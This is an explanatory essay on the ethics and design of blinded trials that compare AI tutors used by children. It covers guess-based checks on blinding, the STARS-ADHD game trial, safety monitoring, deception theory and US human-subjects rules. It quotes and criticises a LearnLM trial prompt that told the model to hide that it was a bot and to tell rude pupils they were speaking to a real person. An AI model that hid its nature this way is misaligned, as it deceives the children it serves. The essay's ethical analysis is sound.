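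The result in the other arm can change that interpretation. Suppose 45 of the 100 children with the older model also say they had the newer one, 25 say the older, and 30 don't know. Their index is −0.20. Children in both arms then favour the newer model equally, perhaps because they hope they have it, and their guesses don't depend on which model they actually have. An index of 0.20 in both arms would be more worrying, because children in each arm would be guessing correctly more often than incorrectly. Researchers report the arms separately because an average would hide the shared preference in the first case.

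A child may guess correctly even if the disguise worked, because a pupil whose marks have improved may conclude that she had the better model. Asking children to guess during the first week, before anyone has learned much, helps to separate this kind of inference from recognition. The question may start children speculating, so researchers could ask only a random few that early. They should also ask why each child chose that answer, since "It said it was Gemini" suggests that the disguise failed, while "I got better at fractions" does not.

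Young children need a different question, because a seven-year-old who has never heard of either company will pick a name at random, and the index will be close to 0 whatever she has noticed about the tutor. Yes-or-no questions are also risky, because young children often agree with whatever an adult suggests. A better method is to show the child two pictures standing for the two tutors and a third for "I don't know", in varying order. A practice round with a marble hidden in one of two boxes could teach the child that not knowing is an acceptable answer. The interviewer should not know which arm the child is in, and the parents should be out of earshot. The interviewer could also ask whether the tutor or anyone else ever told the child the tutor's name. For the youngest children, parents' and teachers' guesses may be more informative, since their beliefs are most likely to affect the results.

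The guess question only works if the family knows there are two versions. In a trial at step 2 of the scale, asking it would reveal what the researchers had hidden.

### A blinded trial with 348 children

Researchers have already run a large blinded trial of software with children, though the software was a video game rather than a chatbot. In *A novel digital intervention for actively reducing severity of paediatric ADHD (STARS-ADHD)*, Kollins, DeLoss and colleagues (2020) tested AKL-T01, a game that Akili Interactive Labs designed to improve attention. At 20 US institutions, they randomly assigned 348 children aged 8 to 12 to AKL-T01 or a different game. The children were to play at home for 25 minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks.

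In AKL-T01, children steer a character through a course and collect objects while the software keeps adjusting the difficulty. In the control game, they connect letters in a grid to spell words. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) summary reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN200026 · Akili Interactive Labs, Inc* (2020), the control offered similar rewards and engagement but lacked the adaptive algorithm.

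The two games look nothing alike, so the blinding depended on each family seeing only one of them and not knowing which was supposed to help. To help protect the blinding, the researchers excluded children with a sibling in the trial and children who had been in an earlier study of the company's game, according to the registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Software Treatment for Actively Reducing Severity of ADHD (STARS-ADHD)*.

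The researchers' public entry describes a trial of "two videogame-like (iPad-based) digital therapies" and labels both as active comparators. A parent who read it would have learned that there were two games, but not that one was a control. The consent form may have told families more. Whether they knew about the control matters because children on ADHD medication had to stop taking it before the trial, and a parent might not agree to that for a spelling game. Children on medication were eligible only if it was not working optimally.

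On a computerised attention test, the average score rose by 0.93 points with AKL-T01 and 0.03 with the word game, a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations (p = 0.006). Parents' and clinicians' ratings did not show the same benefit, and the FDA summary reports no statistically meaningful difference on seven rating scales. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at a video game-like digital intervention*, Bruno Bonnechère of the University of Cambridge pointed out that children in both groups felt they had improved by a similar amount, and that parents noticed only slightly more improvement with AKL-T01.

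An open-label study of the same game had much more encouraging results. All 206 children, aged 8 to 14, played AKL-T01, and ratings of their symptoms and impairment improved significantly within a month. Many of them were also taking stimulants, so the two studies are not directly comparable. The open-label study also had no control group, so its results do not show how much of the improvement came from the game and how much from parents' hopes or changes that would have happened anyway. The FDA allowed the company to market the game for improving attention on computerised tests, with a warning that patients might not see benefits in typical behavioural symptoms.

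Akili then used the flat result in the control group to justify running trials without one. *Two single arm trials of AKL-T01, a digital therapeutic* reports tests of the game on adolescents and adults, all of whom received it. The paper's *Supplementary Materials* argue that the attention test shows little or no placebo effect in young people, and that giving patients a sham treatment also raises ethical problems. This is a reasonable argument for using fewer control groups, but without one it is hard to tell why the adolescents improved by 2.64 points, almost three times as much as the younger children.

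It is also hard to be sure the blinding in STARS-ADHD worked, since a family given a spelling game might have guessed that it was not the treatment. In *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*, Lutz, Offidani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 14 trials of digital treatments, including this one, and concluded that it is difficult to design a control that has no effect but still seems credible enough to keep participants blind. In *Challenges With the Use of Digital Sham*, Bos, Preller and colleagues (2023) found 68 studies that compared a digital treatment with a sham, and none of the shams had been validated beforehand. They warn that a control less engaging than the treatment can make a useless treatment look effective. In STARS-ADHD, both groups completed more than 80% of the recommended sessions, which is some reassurance on that point.

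A control can resemble the tested product more closely. In *Multicenter randomized trial of a digital therapeutic game for executive function*, the control group played the same driving game with the multitasking removed. Psychiatrists who did not know which group each child was in found greater improvement in the children who played the full game. Two chatbots in the same homework app can look even more alike.

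### Keeping children safe while the arms are hidden

While a blinded trial is running, someone has to be able to see which arm each child is in. This is usually an independent monitoring committee, whose members neither work for the company nor run the trial. For a trial of an AI tutor, the committee might include a child psychiatrist and a statistician.

The side effects in STARS-ADHD show why the committee needs to see results by arm. Of the 348 children, 15 (4.3%) had side effects that were definitely or possibly related to playing. Twelve of them were among the 180 children given AKL-T01 (6.7%), and three were among the 168 given the word game (1.8%). If the games were equally likely to cause side effects, a split at least this lopsided against AKL-T01 would occur in about 1 in 40 trials. The side effects were mostly mild, such as frustration and headaches, and gave no reason to stop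 the trial. But if side effects were more serious, a committee that saw only the total could miss a dangerous product.

In a trial of AI tutors, the committee would look for harms such as sexual content or encouragement of self-harm. The same software should screen the conversations in both arms. If researchers relied on each company's own filter, the model with the more sensitive filter would be reported more often and look more dangerous. Whoever judges how serious an incident was should not know which model was involved.

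Staff can usually help a child without learning which arm the child is in. If a conversation turns dangerous, the person on call can read it, pause the app and phone the parents without knowing which model wrote the messages. No one should delay these steps to protect the blinding.

Researchers should decide before the trial when they will reveal which arm a child is in. They should reveal it if a clinician or the school's child protection lead needs to know the model to decide what to do next. They should also reveal it if a company warns of a serious fault in one of the models, since staff will have to find the children who are using it. A parent whose child has been harmed should also be told which product to avoid at home. Someone must be able to look up the arm at any hour, and a log should record who did so and why. The people marking the child's tests can stay blind. The child's results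 should stay in the analysis, because removing children harmed by a model would make that model look better than it is.

The trial also needs rules for stopping altogether. Some events, such as a model giving a child instructions for self-harm, should pause it after a single case. For less serious problems, the committee compares the arms at planned intervals. Repeated comparisons increase the risk of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, two equally good models would appear to differ about 14% of the time. The committee should therefore require very strong evidence that one model teaches better before ending the trial early for that reason. It can act on weaker evidence of harm, because losing a trial unnecessarily is less serious than letting a child be injured.

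Pausing only one arm would reveal the assignments, because some pupils' tutors would stop working while their classmates' kept working. The app could instead move every child to the same fallback, such as pre-written hints, while the committee investigates.

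## Is hiding the model's identity from a child deception?

To blind a chatbot trial, researchers may rename the chatbot "Tutor", remove the company's name from its error messages and script a reply for children who ask what it is. These steps withhold information from a child but don't necessarily deceive her. If she knows that she has one of two models but can't tell which, she is only missing a fact, whereas she has a false belief if she thinks the language model writing to her is a woman called Claire.

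Medical researchers have long disagreed about when withholding information becomes deception. In the balanced placebo design, half of the participants get a drug and half a placebo, and researchers tell some people in each half the truth about what they got and others the opposite. A trial that varies an AI model and its label independently has the same four groups. Two researchers who defended the design in 1981 wrote that it was no more deceptive than any other study with a placebo. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, reject this defence. In an ordinary double-blind trial, investigators withhold which treatment each participant will get, but they truthfully say that it will be either the drug or the placebo. In the balanced design, they have to tell two of the four groups something false.

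Um (2024) explains in *Honesty in Human Subject Research* that an ordinary placebo trial is honest because a researcher who says that a pill may be either active medication or sugar does not intentionally cause a belief that the researcher thinks is untrue. A patient may still convince herself that she is taking the real drug, but the researcher's words probably didn't cause that belief. By the same reasoning, the researcher has not deceived a child who knows that her tutor is one of two models and guesses the wrong one.

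### A test that starts from the child's beliefs

Researchers can give a child a false belief in ways that are harder to recognise than a lie: a true but vague sentence, the look of a screen, or silence when the child is bound to assume something false. A test for deception must therefore consider what the child believes as well as what the researchers said.

A blinded trial deceives a child if it depends on her believing something false, rather than just on her not knowing something. One test is whether a researcher could answer her questions with "I can't tell you that until the study ends" without spoiling the trial. Suppose a child who has heard the study explained and used the product for a while asks whether she has the newer of two models. The reply does no damage, because she already knew that this was a secret. But if the product is an AI called Claire, the trial depends on the child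 thinking Claire is a person, and she asks which school Claire teaches at, the same reply gives the secret away. Researchers who designed the trial that way have caused a false belief on purpose.

Leaving out a fact is not always deception. Um imagines a participant who hates pink and would have stayed away if she had known the laboratory walls were pink. The researcher didn't mention the colour because it didn't seem relevant, so the omission wasn't dishonest. It is different when a researcher deliberately misleads people and assumes that no reasonable person would mind. Some families clearly care which company's model is answering their child, and whether a human is involved, so researchers cannot treat these facts as irrelevant.

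### Which steps of the scale involve deception

The table shows how the test applies to the four steps of concealment. Step 3 has two rows because the result depends on what the family heard beforehand.

| Step | What the child probably believes | Would "I can't tell you yet" spoil the trial? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: which disclosed model is answering | "I have one of these two" | No | Incomplete disclosure |
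| 2: that the trial compares versions | "We all have the same tutor", or nothing in particular | Yes | Incomplete disclosure, unless someone encourages the false belief |
| 3: AI or human, after the family has heard that it could be either | "It could be either" | No | Incomplete disclosure |
| 3: AI or human, when the family has heard only about human tutors | "A person is writing to me" | Yes | Deception, if an AI is writing |
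| 4: that there is an experiment | "This is the normal app", or nothing in particular | Yes | Disputed, but the family has no chance to refuse |

A trial at step 1 can still become deceptive if researchers give a child the wrong company's name, let a model misstate who made it, or assure parents that the two models are equally good when earlier tests suggested otherwise.

Step 2 is the hardest to classify. A pupil who hears that her class is trying out "a chatbot" may assume that everyone has the same one, or may never think about it. As long as nobody asks, the researchers have left out a fact. If she asks whether her friend's chatbot is the same as hers, they must either reveal the comparison or confirm something false. They should decide before the trial to answer truthfully, and accept that this may weaken the blinding. Hiding the comparison can also fall short of professional standards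 even when it isn't deceptive. The American Psychological Association (APA) expects psychologists who test experimental treatments to explain at the outset how they will assign people to groups.

At step 3, a human posing as an AI is as deceptive as an AI posing as a human. In the experiment by Vu and colleagues, a researcher typed both tutors' messages and so deceived the students about the "AI" tutor, though the students were adults.

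Um classes covert research, in which people do not know they are in a study, as a form of deception. That seems right if a school has told families that every pupil gets the same app. It is less clear for a commercial app that changes every week, since its users may have no beliefs about experiments. But whether a test counts as deception matters less at step 4 than elsewhere, because an unannounced test that contains no false statement can still take away more of a family's choice than a small lie told to a family that agreed to take part in a study.

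### When psychologists may deceive

Standard 8.07 of the APA's ethics code, which Miller and colleagues quote in full, is the best-known attempt to reconcile deception with research ethics. Under part (a), psychologists may use deception only if the study's significant expected value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. Part (b) forbids deceiving people about research that is likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Under part (c), psychologists must explain the deception as early as they can, no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. The standard has no separate clause for children.

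In APA's draft revision of the code, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), the corresponding rule still requires that no honest method could achieve the study's value, but it no longer requires that value to be significant. Read literally, the new wording could allow a fairly trivial study as long as deception was the only way to do it. The revision was still a draft in August 2026, when its drafters were due to discuss it at the association's annual convention, according to APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

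The code binds only the association's members, and most people who test AI products are not members, but it is still a useful standard. Its most important requirement here is that deception be used only when no honest method is available. A company that wants to know which of two models teaches fractions better has an honest method, because it can name both models and hide only which one each child has, so it cannot justify deceiving anyone, however valuable the answer is.

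The requirement is harder to apply when an honest method exists but requires more resources. Without false labels, a trial needs about four times as many pupils to measure how much a model's name affects learning. A doctoral student might reasonably call the larger trial unfeasible, but a company whose app already has hundreds of thousands of users could not, even if it would find the smaller trial more convenient.

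### Whether a harmless deception wrongs anyone

Some questions do seem to need deception. Um cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. If they had known the shocks were fake, their obedience would have meant little. Um also mentions educational studies that give students false scores to find out how feedback affects their motivation. A comparable question about AI is whether children confide more in a tutor they believe is human. If they do, companies may need to know before they give their products human names, and the children who benefit from the answer could far outnumber those in the study. Someone who judges research by its consequences can argue that this benefit justifies a short, mild deception followed by an explanation.

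Defenders can add that adults deceive children all the time. Miller and colleagues quote Clifford Nass, a communication professor at Stanford, who said that teachers often tell students they are doing well because it will help them, not because it is true. Miller and colleagues reply that people usually justify such deceptions as being good for the person deceived. Unlike a teacher who overpraises a nervous pupil, a researcher who misleads a child is trying to learn something that will help others.

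Um's deeper objection is that deception can wrong people without harming them. Um argues that people's basic interest in being in touch with reality gives them a right not to be deceived without good reason. A person can have this right about her bank balance even if she has no plans for the money. On this view, a child who receives excellent maths help from an AI she takes for a person may have lost nothing and still have a complaint. Her complaint doesn't depend on whether she ever finds out or would be upset.

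Um thinks the right can give way to something more important, such as saving a life or making an urgent medical discovery, and allows that a study's expected value may sometimes justify deception. Standard 8.07 also allows some deception for valuable research, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Under the standard, researchers who meet all its conditions have done what they owe participants, but Um would say that meeting them does not by itself make the study honest. Paying the participants, apologising or explaining everything afterwards cannot give them back the choice they should have had at the start.

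A more practical dispute is about who decides whether a deception is trivial. Wendler and Miller proposed in 2004 that ethics committees should consider a deceptive study only if it does not mislead people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. Um objects that this rule relies on guessing what a reasonable person would mind, when the point of consent is to ask the particular person. Miller and colleagues cite a 1989 study of disguised questionnaires about alcohol as evidence that learning of a deception distresses at least some participants, while Um cites it for the finding that most would take part again. These findings are compatible, but a committee that goes by the majority will approve the study, and the few who mind will learn of the deception too late to refuse.

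Um's argument about what the child is owed is convincing, but it doesn't settle how much weight that obligation should have. Most trials of AI products don't raise this question, because the company can learn what it wants to know without deceiving the child. The study of whether children confide in apparent humans is an exception. The case for deception in that study would be much stronger if researchers had already shown the effect in adults and had a specific reason to think that children differ.

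Deception also affects the adults who carry it out. Miller and colleagues worry that it weakens researchers' habit of honesty and distorts onlookers' view of what is acceptable. Um quotes a former accomplice in a deceptive experiment who still felt "doubtful and guilty" about taking part. In a school, the accomplices would be tutors and teachers, and the onlookers would include the pupils' classmates.

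### What childhood changes

Most participants in deceptive psychology studies have been psychology undergraduates, who often know that experimenters sometimes mislead people. Miller and colleagues think patients are different because they legitimately expect clinicians to tell them the truth. Deceiving patients can put them off future research and, worse, make them doubt what their doctors say about their treatment. Schoolchildren are more like the patients than the undergraduates. They rely heavily on what adults tell them in order to learn, and they extend some of that trust to an app a teacher tells them to open. A pupil who finds out that her friendly tutor was a program may start to doubt other things she is told at school.

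Miller and colleagues are most critical of deception by someone the participant already depends on. In one study, 13 women with irritable bowel syndrome were told that the researchers were testing four drugs that had proved effective, but some of the treatments were placebos. The women's regular gastroenterologist carried out the study, and Miller and colleagues point out that another clinician could have done the procedure. The equivalent in a school would be a class teacher who introduces an AI to her own pupils as a human tutor. Using a stranger would still deceive the pupils, but it would do less damage to a relationship they need every day.

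Children are likely to be worse at working out what an adult has left unsaid. A parent who reads that tutors "may use AI tools" might suspect that an AI will write some of the messages. A ten-year-old might picture the tutor using something like a calculator. So wording that is merely incomplete for the parent can give the child a false belief. Before a trial, researchers can easily check for this by reading the explanation to a few children of the same age who will not take part and asking who they think would be writing to them. If most of them get it wrong, the wording needs to change. Being younger is not always a disadvantage, though, since a fifteen-year-old who uses chatbots every evening may recognise AI writing sooner than her parents do.

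Refusing is also harder for children than for adults, who can close the window if they sense that something is wrong with an online study. During a trial in a maths lesson, pupils cannot leave, and they are in front of a teacher who marks their work and classmates who will notice if they do something else. A pupil who suspects that her tutor is a bot may have to accuse an adult of lying to find out. The APA's draft code would require psychologists to make reasonable efforts to address the adverse effects of such differences in power.

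Telling the parents the truth protects the child's welfare, because they can judge the risks and keep an eye on her, but it does not change what she believes. If the parents know that Claire is an AI and the child doesn't, the researchers have still deceived the child and have also recruited her parents to help.

### What the LearnLM and Eedi trial told its pupils

The LearnLM and Eedi trial ran from 13 May to 30 June 2025 in classes that already used Eedi for an hour a week. The researchers assigned 91 of the 165 pupils to pre-written hints and the other 74 to chat sessions, some with a human tutor alone and some with a tutor supervising LearnLM.

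The pupils whose tutors had LearnLM's help were probably no worse off for it. They corrected their mistake on the next attempt 93.0% of the time, compared with 91.2% after a session with a human tutor alone and 65.4% after a hint. On the first question of the next topic, pupils who had received only a hint had the lowest success rate, 56.2%. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on that question was uncertain, but the researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that its sessions were better.

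The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers, and they checked every message before a pupil saw it. When tutors later reviewed the drafts they had edited or rewritten, they found five factual errors but no harmful content. That review would have missed any mistakes in drafts that tutors had approved unchanged, but nothing in the results suggests that the sessions put anyone at risk. If the trial wronged its pupils, it did so in Um's sense, without harming them.

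The pupils agreed to take part knowing that their tutors might rely on AI support, so the researchers did not hide AI altogether. A pupil who strongly objected to AI had a reason to decline. But "support" is vague and understates how much the AI did. LearnLM drafted the messages in 467 of the 971 tutoring sessions that the researchers analysed. The tutors sent 74.4% of its 3,617 drafts without changing a character, or about six of roughly eight drafts in a typical session.

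The screen looked the same in both kinds of session, so it gave no further clue. On its own, this is ordinary blinding, and it mattered because pupils could cancel a session and get a hint instead. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* argues that cancellations before the first message could not distort the comparison, because pupils did not yet know which kind of session they had. This rules out cancellations due to a dislike of AI, but pupils could still have cancelled one kind of session more often if it took longer to start.

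The prompt is harder to defend. The researchers deserve credit for publishing it in an appendix, since many companies keep such prompts private. It instructs LearnLM to act as a named mathematics tutor ("Claire" in the worked example), tells it "Do not let students know you are a bot", and forbids the words "bot" and "AI" in its replies. One sample reply for rude pupils asks the pupil to "please remember you are speaking to a real person". Others warn that the tutor will inform the pupil's teacher.

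An instruction to a model can deceive a child only if a resulting message reaches them, and the researchers do not report whether any pupil received the "real person" reply or asked if the tutor was a bot. If a pupil did receive it, the reply would have been partly true, because a qualified teacher had approved it, was responsible for it and was reading the conversation, including any rude messages. Someone who signs a letter that an assistant drafted is not usually lying about who sent it, and the tutors had the same authority over LearnLM's drafts, which they were told to revise until they were satisfied.

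The comparison with a letter is imperfect. Most adults know that important people have help with their letters, but a thirteen-year-old who reads that she is speaking to a real person will probably conclude that a person wrote the words. In most cases, a person had only approved them. It is also unclear whose name she would have seen. The prompt takes the tutor's name from a field called "BotName", and the researchers do not explain whether this was the name of the teacher on duty. If it was instead an invented name for the software, the pupil would also have been wrong about who was there.

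Under the test, hiding which sessions used LearnLM was incomplete disclosure, provided that the pupils understood what "AI support" could mean. If a pupil asked who was writing, tutors in both kinds of session could have preserved the blinding by giving the same true answer: "A teacher checks every message here. In some chats an AI writes them first, and we can't tell you which until the study ends." The instruction to conceal the bot went further than the blinding required. It was a plan to leave any pupil who asked directly with a false belief, although the supervising tutor could have overruled it.

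The "real person" reply also fails the first part of standard 8.07, because an honest alternative was available. "Please remember that a teacher is reading this" would have been true in every session and just as likely to make a rude pupil behave. The fault is small, and rewriting a few lines of the prompt would have corrected it. It probably came from copying the manner of Eedi's human tutors rather than from a wish to mislead, since the sample reply is what a human tutor might say.

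It is unclear what the pupils believed. One tutor said in an interview that LearnLM's frequent use of emojis came across as "a bit fake" and that students picked up on it, so some may have suspected something. The researchers invited every pupil to fill in a survey after the trial, and 27 did. The researchers report the pupils' ratings of how helpful the support was, but no question about whom the pupils thought they had been talking to, which would have shown how well the explanation had worked.

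The paper does not mention parental permission or debriefing, though the researchers may have obtained permission through the schools and told the pupils afterwards which sessions had used LearnLM. These are significant omissions from a report on a trial with children as young as 13, because permission and debriefing are two of the main ways to make up for concealment.

The researchers describe the review by Google DeepMind's own ethics committee as independent, and it may well have been independent of the team that ran the trial. But as a safeguard in deceptive research, Miller and colleagues call for a committee with no vested interest in the study. A committee inside Google obviously has difficulty meeting that standard when judging whether a Google study is valuable enough to justify keeping something from children. This doesn't show that the committee judged wrongly. An outside committee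 might have approved the same trial, though it might also have asked about the line on real people.

### A writing study that hid the comparison

A classroom study in June and July 2026 concealed a different fact. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested MAIKE, a chatbot that helps students improve an argumentative essay by asking them questions. The 67 participants came from classes at four Swiss secondary schools and were 12 to 19 years old, with a median age of 17, so many were nearly adults and some already were. Of the 67, 65 agreed to let the researchers use their data.

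The students wrote an essay on whether using AI changes what it means to learn, then revised it with a chatbot's help. The researchers randomly gave 31 of them MAIKE, which analyses the essay for weak arguments and chooses its questions accordingly. The other 34 had a simpler chatbot with a single set of tutoring instructions. Both chatbots had the same screen and buttons, and the researchers had instructed both not to write any of the essay. The difference was in the design around the language model, which was the same for both.

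Favero and colleagues did not tell the students that the study compared two chatbots. They called each one "the chatbot" so that students in both groups would have similar expectations. This puts the study at step 2 of the scale. The students knew that they were in a study and that they were talking to an AI, and the researchers do not report telling them anything false. Some students probably assumed that the whole class had the same chatbot, and the wording did not discourage this. If one of them had asked, the researchers would have had to either break the blinding or withhold the truth.

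The MAIKE researchers had a better reason for not telling students about the two chatbots than the LearnLM researchers had for their prompt. Students in both groups sat in the same classrooms, and MAIKE typically took 18.3 seconds to reply while the simpler chatbot took 4.1. If students had known there were two versions, they could have compared screens and worked out within minutes which one they had. This mattered most for measuring their opinions, because people's opinions are easily swayed by what they think they are using. The researchers found no evidence of a difference between the groups on seven scales in the final questionnaire.

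The essays were also similar. Excluding three students who barely engaged with the task, scores improved for 12 of the 30 who used MAIKE and 13 of the 32 who used the simpler chatbot. MAIKE users devoted more of their messages to ideas (56% against 44%), and none of them got a lower overall score, while three students in the other group did. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

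The concealment was also less serious than in the LearnLM trial because students knew that they were talking to a machine. A student who would tell a person something that she wouldn't tell a machine could decide what to type with that in mind, and a family that didn't want AI involved in schoolwork could see that it was. Few people would have decided differently if they had known that there were two versions. Um would answer that those few were still entitled to decide for themselves, and one more sentence in the information sheet would have let them: "We are testing different ways for a chatbot to ask questions." This might have made some students curious about their neighbours' screens, but it would not have told them which version they had or which one the researchers hoped would do better.

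Favero and colleagues report more about how they dealt with families. Teachers gave information sheets to the students and their parents, who had up to a month after the session to ask the researchers to remove a student's data. An ethics committee at EPFL, the Swiss university where one of the authors works, approved the study. Students who did not want to share their data still had to do the chatbot activity as classwork, but the software protected them from pressure over the data by hiding their decision from teachers and classmates.

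The paper's main text does not mention telling the students afterwards that there had been two chatbots. The session took about two hours, and a few minutes at the end would have been enough to explain the comparison and let curious students try the other chatbot.

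## What do US rules on research with children allow?

Many American researchers have to follow 45 CFR 46, the federal regulations on research with human subjects, whether or not they belong to the APA. The general part, usually called the Common Rule, covers research that participating federal departments conduct, fund or otherwise regulate. Subpart D adds protections for children in research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or supports. A company that tests its own product with its own money often doesn't have to follow either part.

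The regulations will usually apply if a federal grant pays for a comparison of two homework chatbots. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, which gives the text as of June 2026, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A child becomes a research subject when researchers obtain information about her through an intervention, which includes changing her surroundings for research purposes. Swapping the model behind a chat window probably counts as an intervention, even if nothing on the screen changes.

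### Four categories of risk and benefit

An ethics committee must decide which category of Subpart D a study belongs to, unless the study is exempt. The categories are named after their section numbers, and HHS publishes the full text.

| Section | Risk to the child | Direct benefit to the child | Main further conditions | Parents who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 404 | Minimal | Not required | None | One can be enough |
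| 405 | More than minimal | Possible | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as with the available alternatives | One can be enough |
| 406 | A minor increase over minimal | Not expected | The study is likely to yield vital knowledge about the children's disorder or condition, through experiences much like those they already have or can expect | Both |
| 407 | No fixed limit | Not required | The study addresses a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare, and the HHS Secretary approves it after consulting experts and the public | Both |

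Where the table says "both", one parent's permission is enough if the other parent is dead, unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or if only one parent has legal responsibility for the child.

For most trials of homework tutors, researchers will seek approval under section 404. If a tutor poses more than minimal risk, they can try section 405, but they need evidence that the tutor might offer the children at least as good a balance of benefit and risk as the available alternatives. They could not use section 405 to justify giving one arm a risky chatbot that they had deliberately made worse at teaching.

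Section 406 is unlikely to help either, because it requires the children to have a disorder or condition. SACHRP's *Appendix B*, a set of recommendations from a committee that advised HHS on research ethics, defines a condition as a characteristic that established evidence has linked to worse health or well-being. Severe difficulty with numbers might qualify, but a twelve-year-old's being behind on fractions probably would not. The committee did allow some flexibility, and thought, for example, that healthy pre-school children could count as having a condition in a trial of a vaccine against a common childhood disease.

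SACHRP also recommended that ethics committees judge each procedure in a treatment study separately. A committee that applies this to a blinded chatbot trial cannot use any benefits of the tutoring to justify risks from the blinding, since hiding who built the tutor does not itself benefit the child. In most trials the blinding will be acceptable on its own, provided that staff can look up the model in an emergency.

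Children may also have to give their own agreement, known as assent. An ethics committee decides whether they are capable of it, taking into account their age, maturity and psychological state. If the committee requires assent and a child says no, that decision prevails even if her parents have agreed, according to HHS. A committee can waive assent when a study offers an important health benefit that is available nowhere else, but a trial of an AI maths tutor is unlikely to qualify.

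### Exemptions that shrink when children take part

Some research is exempt from most of the regulations, including the usual requirements for committee review and consent. To be exempt, a study must fit the exempt categories in every part that involves people, so adding one questionnaire that doesn't fit can bring the whole study under review.

Section 104(d)(1) is the most useful exemption for school trials. It applies to children and covers research in ordinary educational settings on normal educational practices, including comparisons of teaching techniques. The practices must be unlikely to harm students' opportunity to learn required material or the assessment of their teachers.

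The regulation does not specify whether an AI tutor is a normal educational practice. The answer may depend on the school district, since some have adopted chatbots and others have restricted them. The condition about learning could also exclude some chatbots. The standard version of GPT-4 in the Turkish trial lowered later exam results, so researchers would struggle to argue that a similar product was unlikely to harm learning. A child using an app at home may also not be in an educational setting.

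Section 104(d)(1) does not mention concealment. Hiding a model's name may be consistent with normal educational practice, because pupils using a school app rarely know which company's model it runs on. Pupils in a trial at step 1 of the scale may even learn more about the AI than they ordinarily would. Arguably, though, hiding the name is not normal practice, since teachers don't usually hide the publisher of a textbook. Telling pupils that an AI is a human teacher is much harder to describe as normal practice.

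Section 104(d)(3) deals with concealment, but only for adults. It exempts studies of "benign behavioral interventions", which must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have lasting bad effects. Playing an online game is one of the regulation's examples. A study in which researchers deceive participants about its nature or purposes is exempt only if the participants were told beforehand that they would be unaware of these or misled about them, and agreed (authorised concealment).

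HHS does not allow this exemption for research with children under Subpart D. The exemption requires the participant's own agreement, which a child cannot legally give, and the regulation does not let a parent agree on the child's behalf. Researchers could plausibly argue that a StudentBench session, in which an adult spends an hour with an unnamed AI tutor, is exempt. If they ran the same session with twelve-year-olds outside school, they would need an ethics committee's approval.

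The exemption for tests and surveys, section 104(d)(2), is also narrower for children. It covers educational tests and the observation of public behaviour if the researchers don't take part in what they observe, but it doesn't cover surveys or interviews. The table shows the effect on the parts of a typical chatbot trial, assuming that researchers also meet the rules on protecting participants' identities.

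| Part of the trial | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two tutors in ordinary lessons | Exempt if this is normal educational practice | Same as for adults |
| A maths test at the end | Exempt | Exempt |
| An hour with an unnamed chatbot outside school | Can be exempt | Needs review |
| A survey about how much participants liked the tutor | Exempt | Needs review, unless it is part of normal teaching |
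| Asking participants which model they think they had | Exempt | Needs review |

As the last row shows, researchers who check the blinding by asking children to guess which arm they are in may lose their exemption, so a team that wants to avoid review could leave the question out. Researchers would do better to accept the review, which need not be slow. If a minimal-risk study is of a type on HHS's list, the committee's chair or one experienced member can approve it, though only the full committee can reject it.

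Academics who analyse an AI company's old records may be exempt too, even if the users were children. Section 104(d)(4) covers them if, for example, they record the data in a form that doesn't readily identify anyone, never contact the users and don't try to re-identify them. The exemption doesn't cover researchers who help design the experiment.

### When researchers may leave something out

When a study is not exempt, researchers must normally tell parents its purposes, length and procedures, the foreseeable risks and benefits, any suitable alternatives, how they will protect confidentiality, whom to contact, and that the family can leave at any time without penalty. A trial at step 1 can meet all of these requirements, because none of them requires researchers to reveal the result of the random draw. Researchers can fully describe the assignment procedure by telling parents, "Your child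 will use one of these two tutors, chosen by chance, and we will tell you which when the study ends."

At step 2 and above, the researchers leave out a purpose or a procedure, so they need the committee's permission. Under section 116(f), a committee may alter the information that researchers give or waive consent altogether, but only if all of these conditions hold:

- The risk is no more than minimal.
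- The research could not practicably be carried out without the change.
- If the study uses identifiable data, it could not practicably use data without names or other identifiers.
- The change will not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- Researchers will give participants or their representatives further relevant information afterwards, whenever this is appropriate.

Subpart D applies the same conditions to parental permission and to assent. A committee can therefore let researchers keep a fact from the parents, the child or both, but it has to justify each decision.

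The regulation also limits how a committee can alter parental consent. Parents must still get the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding. If a reasonable parent would want to know that the "tutor" might be an AI, the committee cannot approve a form that leaves this out. This limit does not apply to a complete waiver, which removes the duty to inform parents as well as the duty to ask their permission. Read literally, the regulation could make it easier for a committee to approve a trial that doesn't ask parents at all than one that asks them but leaves out an important fact. The condition on rights and welfare should prevent most abuses of this gap.

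A different waiver, in section 116(e), does not require the research to be minimal risk. It applies when state or local officials conduct or approve an evaluation of a public benefit or service programme. Whether a school district's AI tutoring scheme is such a programme is debatable.

### Does blinding make openness impracticable?

Supporters of blinding are most likely to rely on the practicability condition. In a 2008 letter to HHS, SACHRP said committees should ask whether the research itself would be impracticable, which is a higher bar than difficulty in obtaining consent. A study can meet the condition if revealing its purpose would bias participants so much that the results would be meaningless. Convenience, cost and speed are not enough by themselves.

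This is a real argument for concealment, but it usually supports only step 1 of the scale, because step 1 is enough to remove an expectancy effect from a comparison of two models.

The Swiss study of MAIKE is a harder case because students in the same room could have recognised their chatbot by its speed. As far as its report shows, the study was not subject to the US rules. If it had been, its researchers could have argued that being open with students would distort their ratings. A committee could have replied that they should instead put the two groups in separate rooms or match the chatbots' reply times. If neither was feasible and ratings were the main outcome, the argument for an alteration would be fairly strong. It would be weaker if the main outcome were a test that students took later without the chatbot.

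A trial with false labels costs less than an honest one because it needs far fewer pupils, but under SACHRP's interpretation that saving alone would not justify the false labels. The case for false labels would be stronger if there were too few suitable pupils for an honest trial, for example in a study of children with a rare disability.

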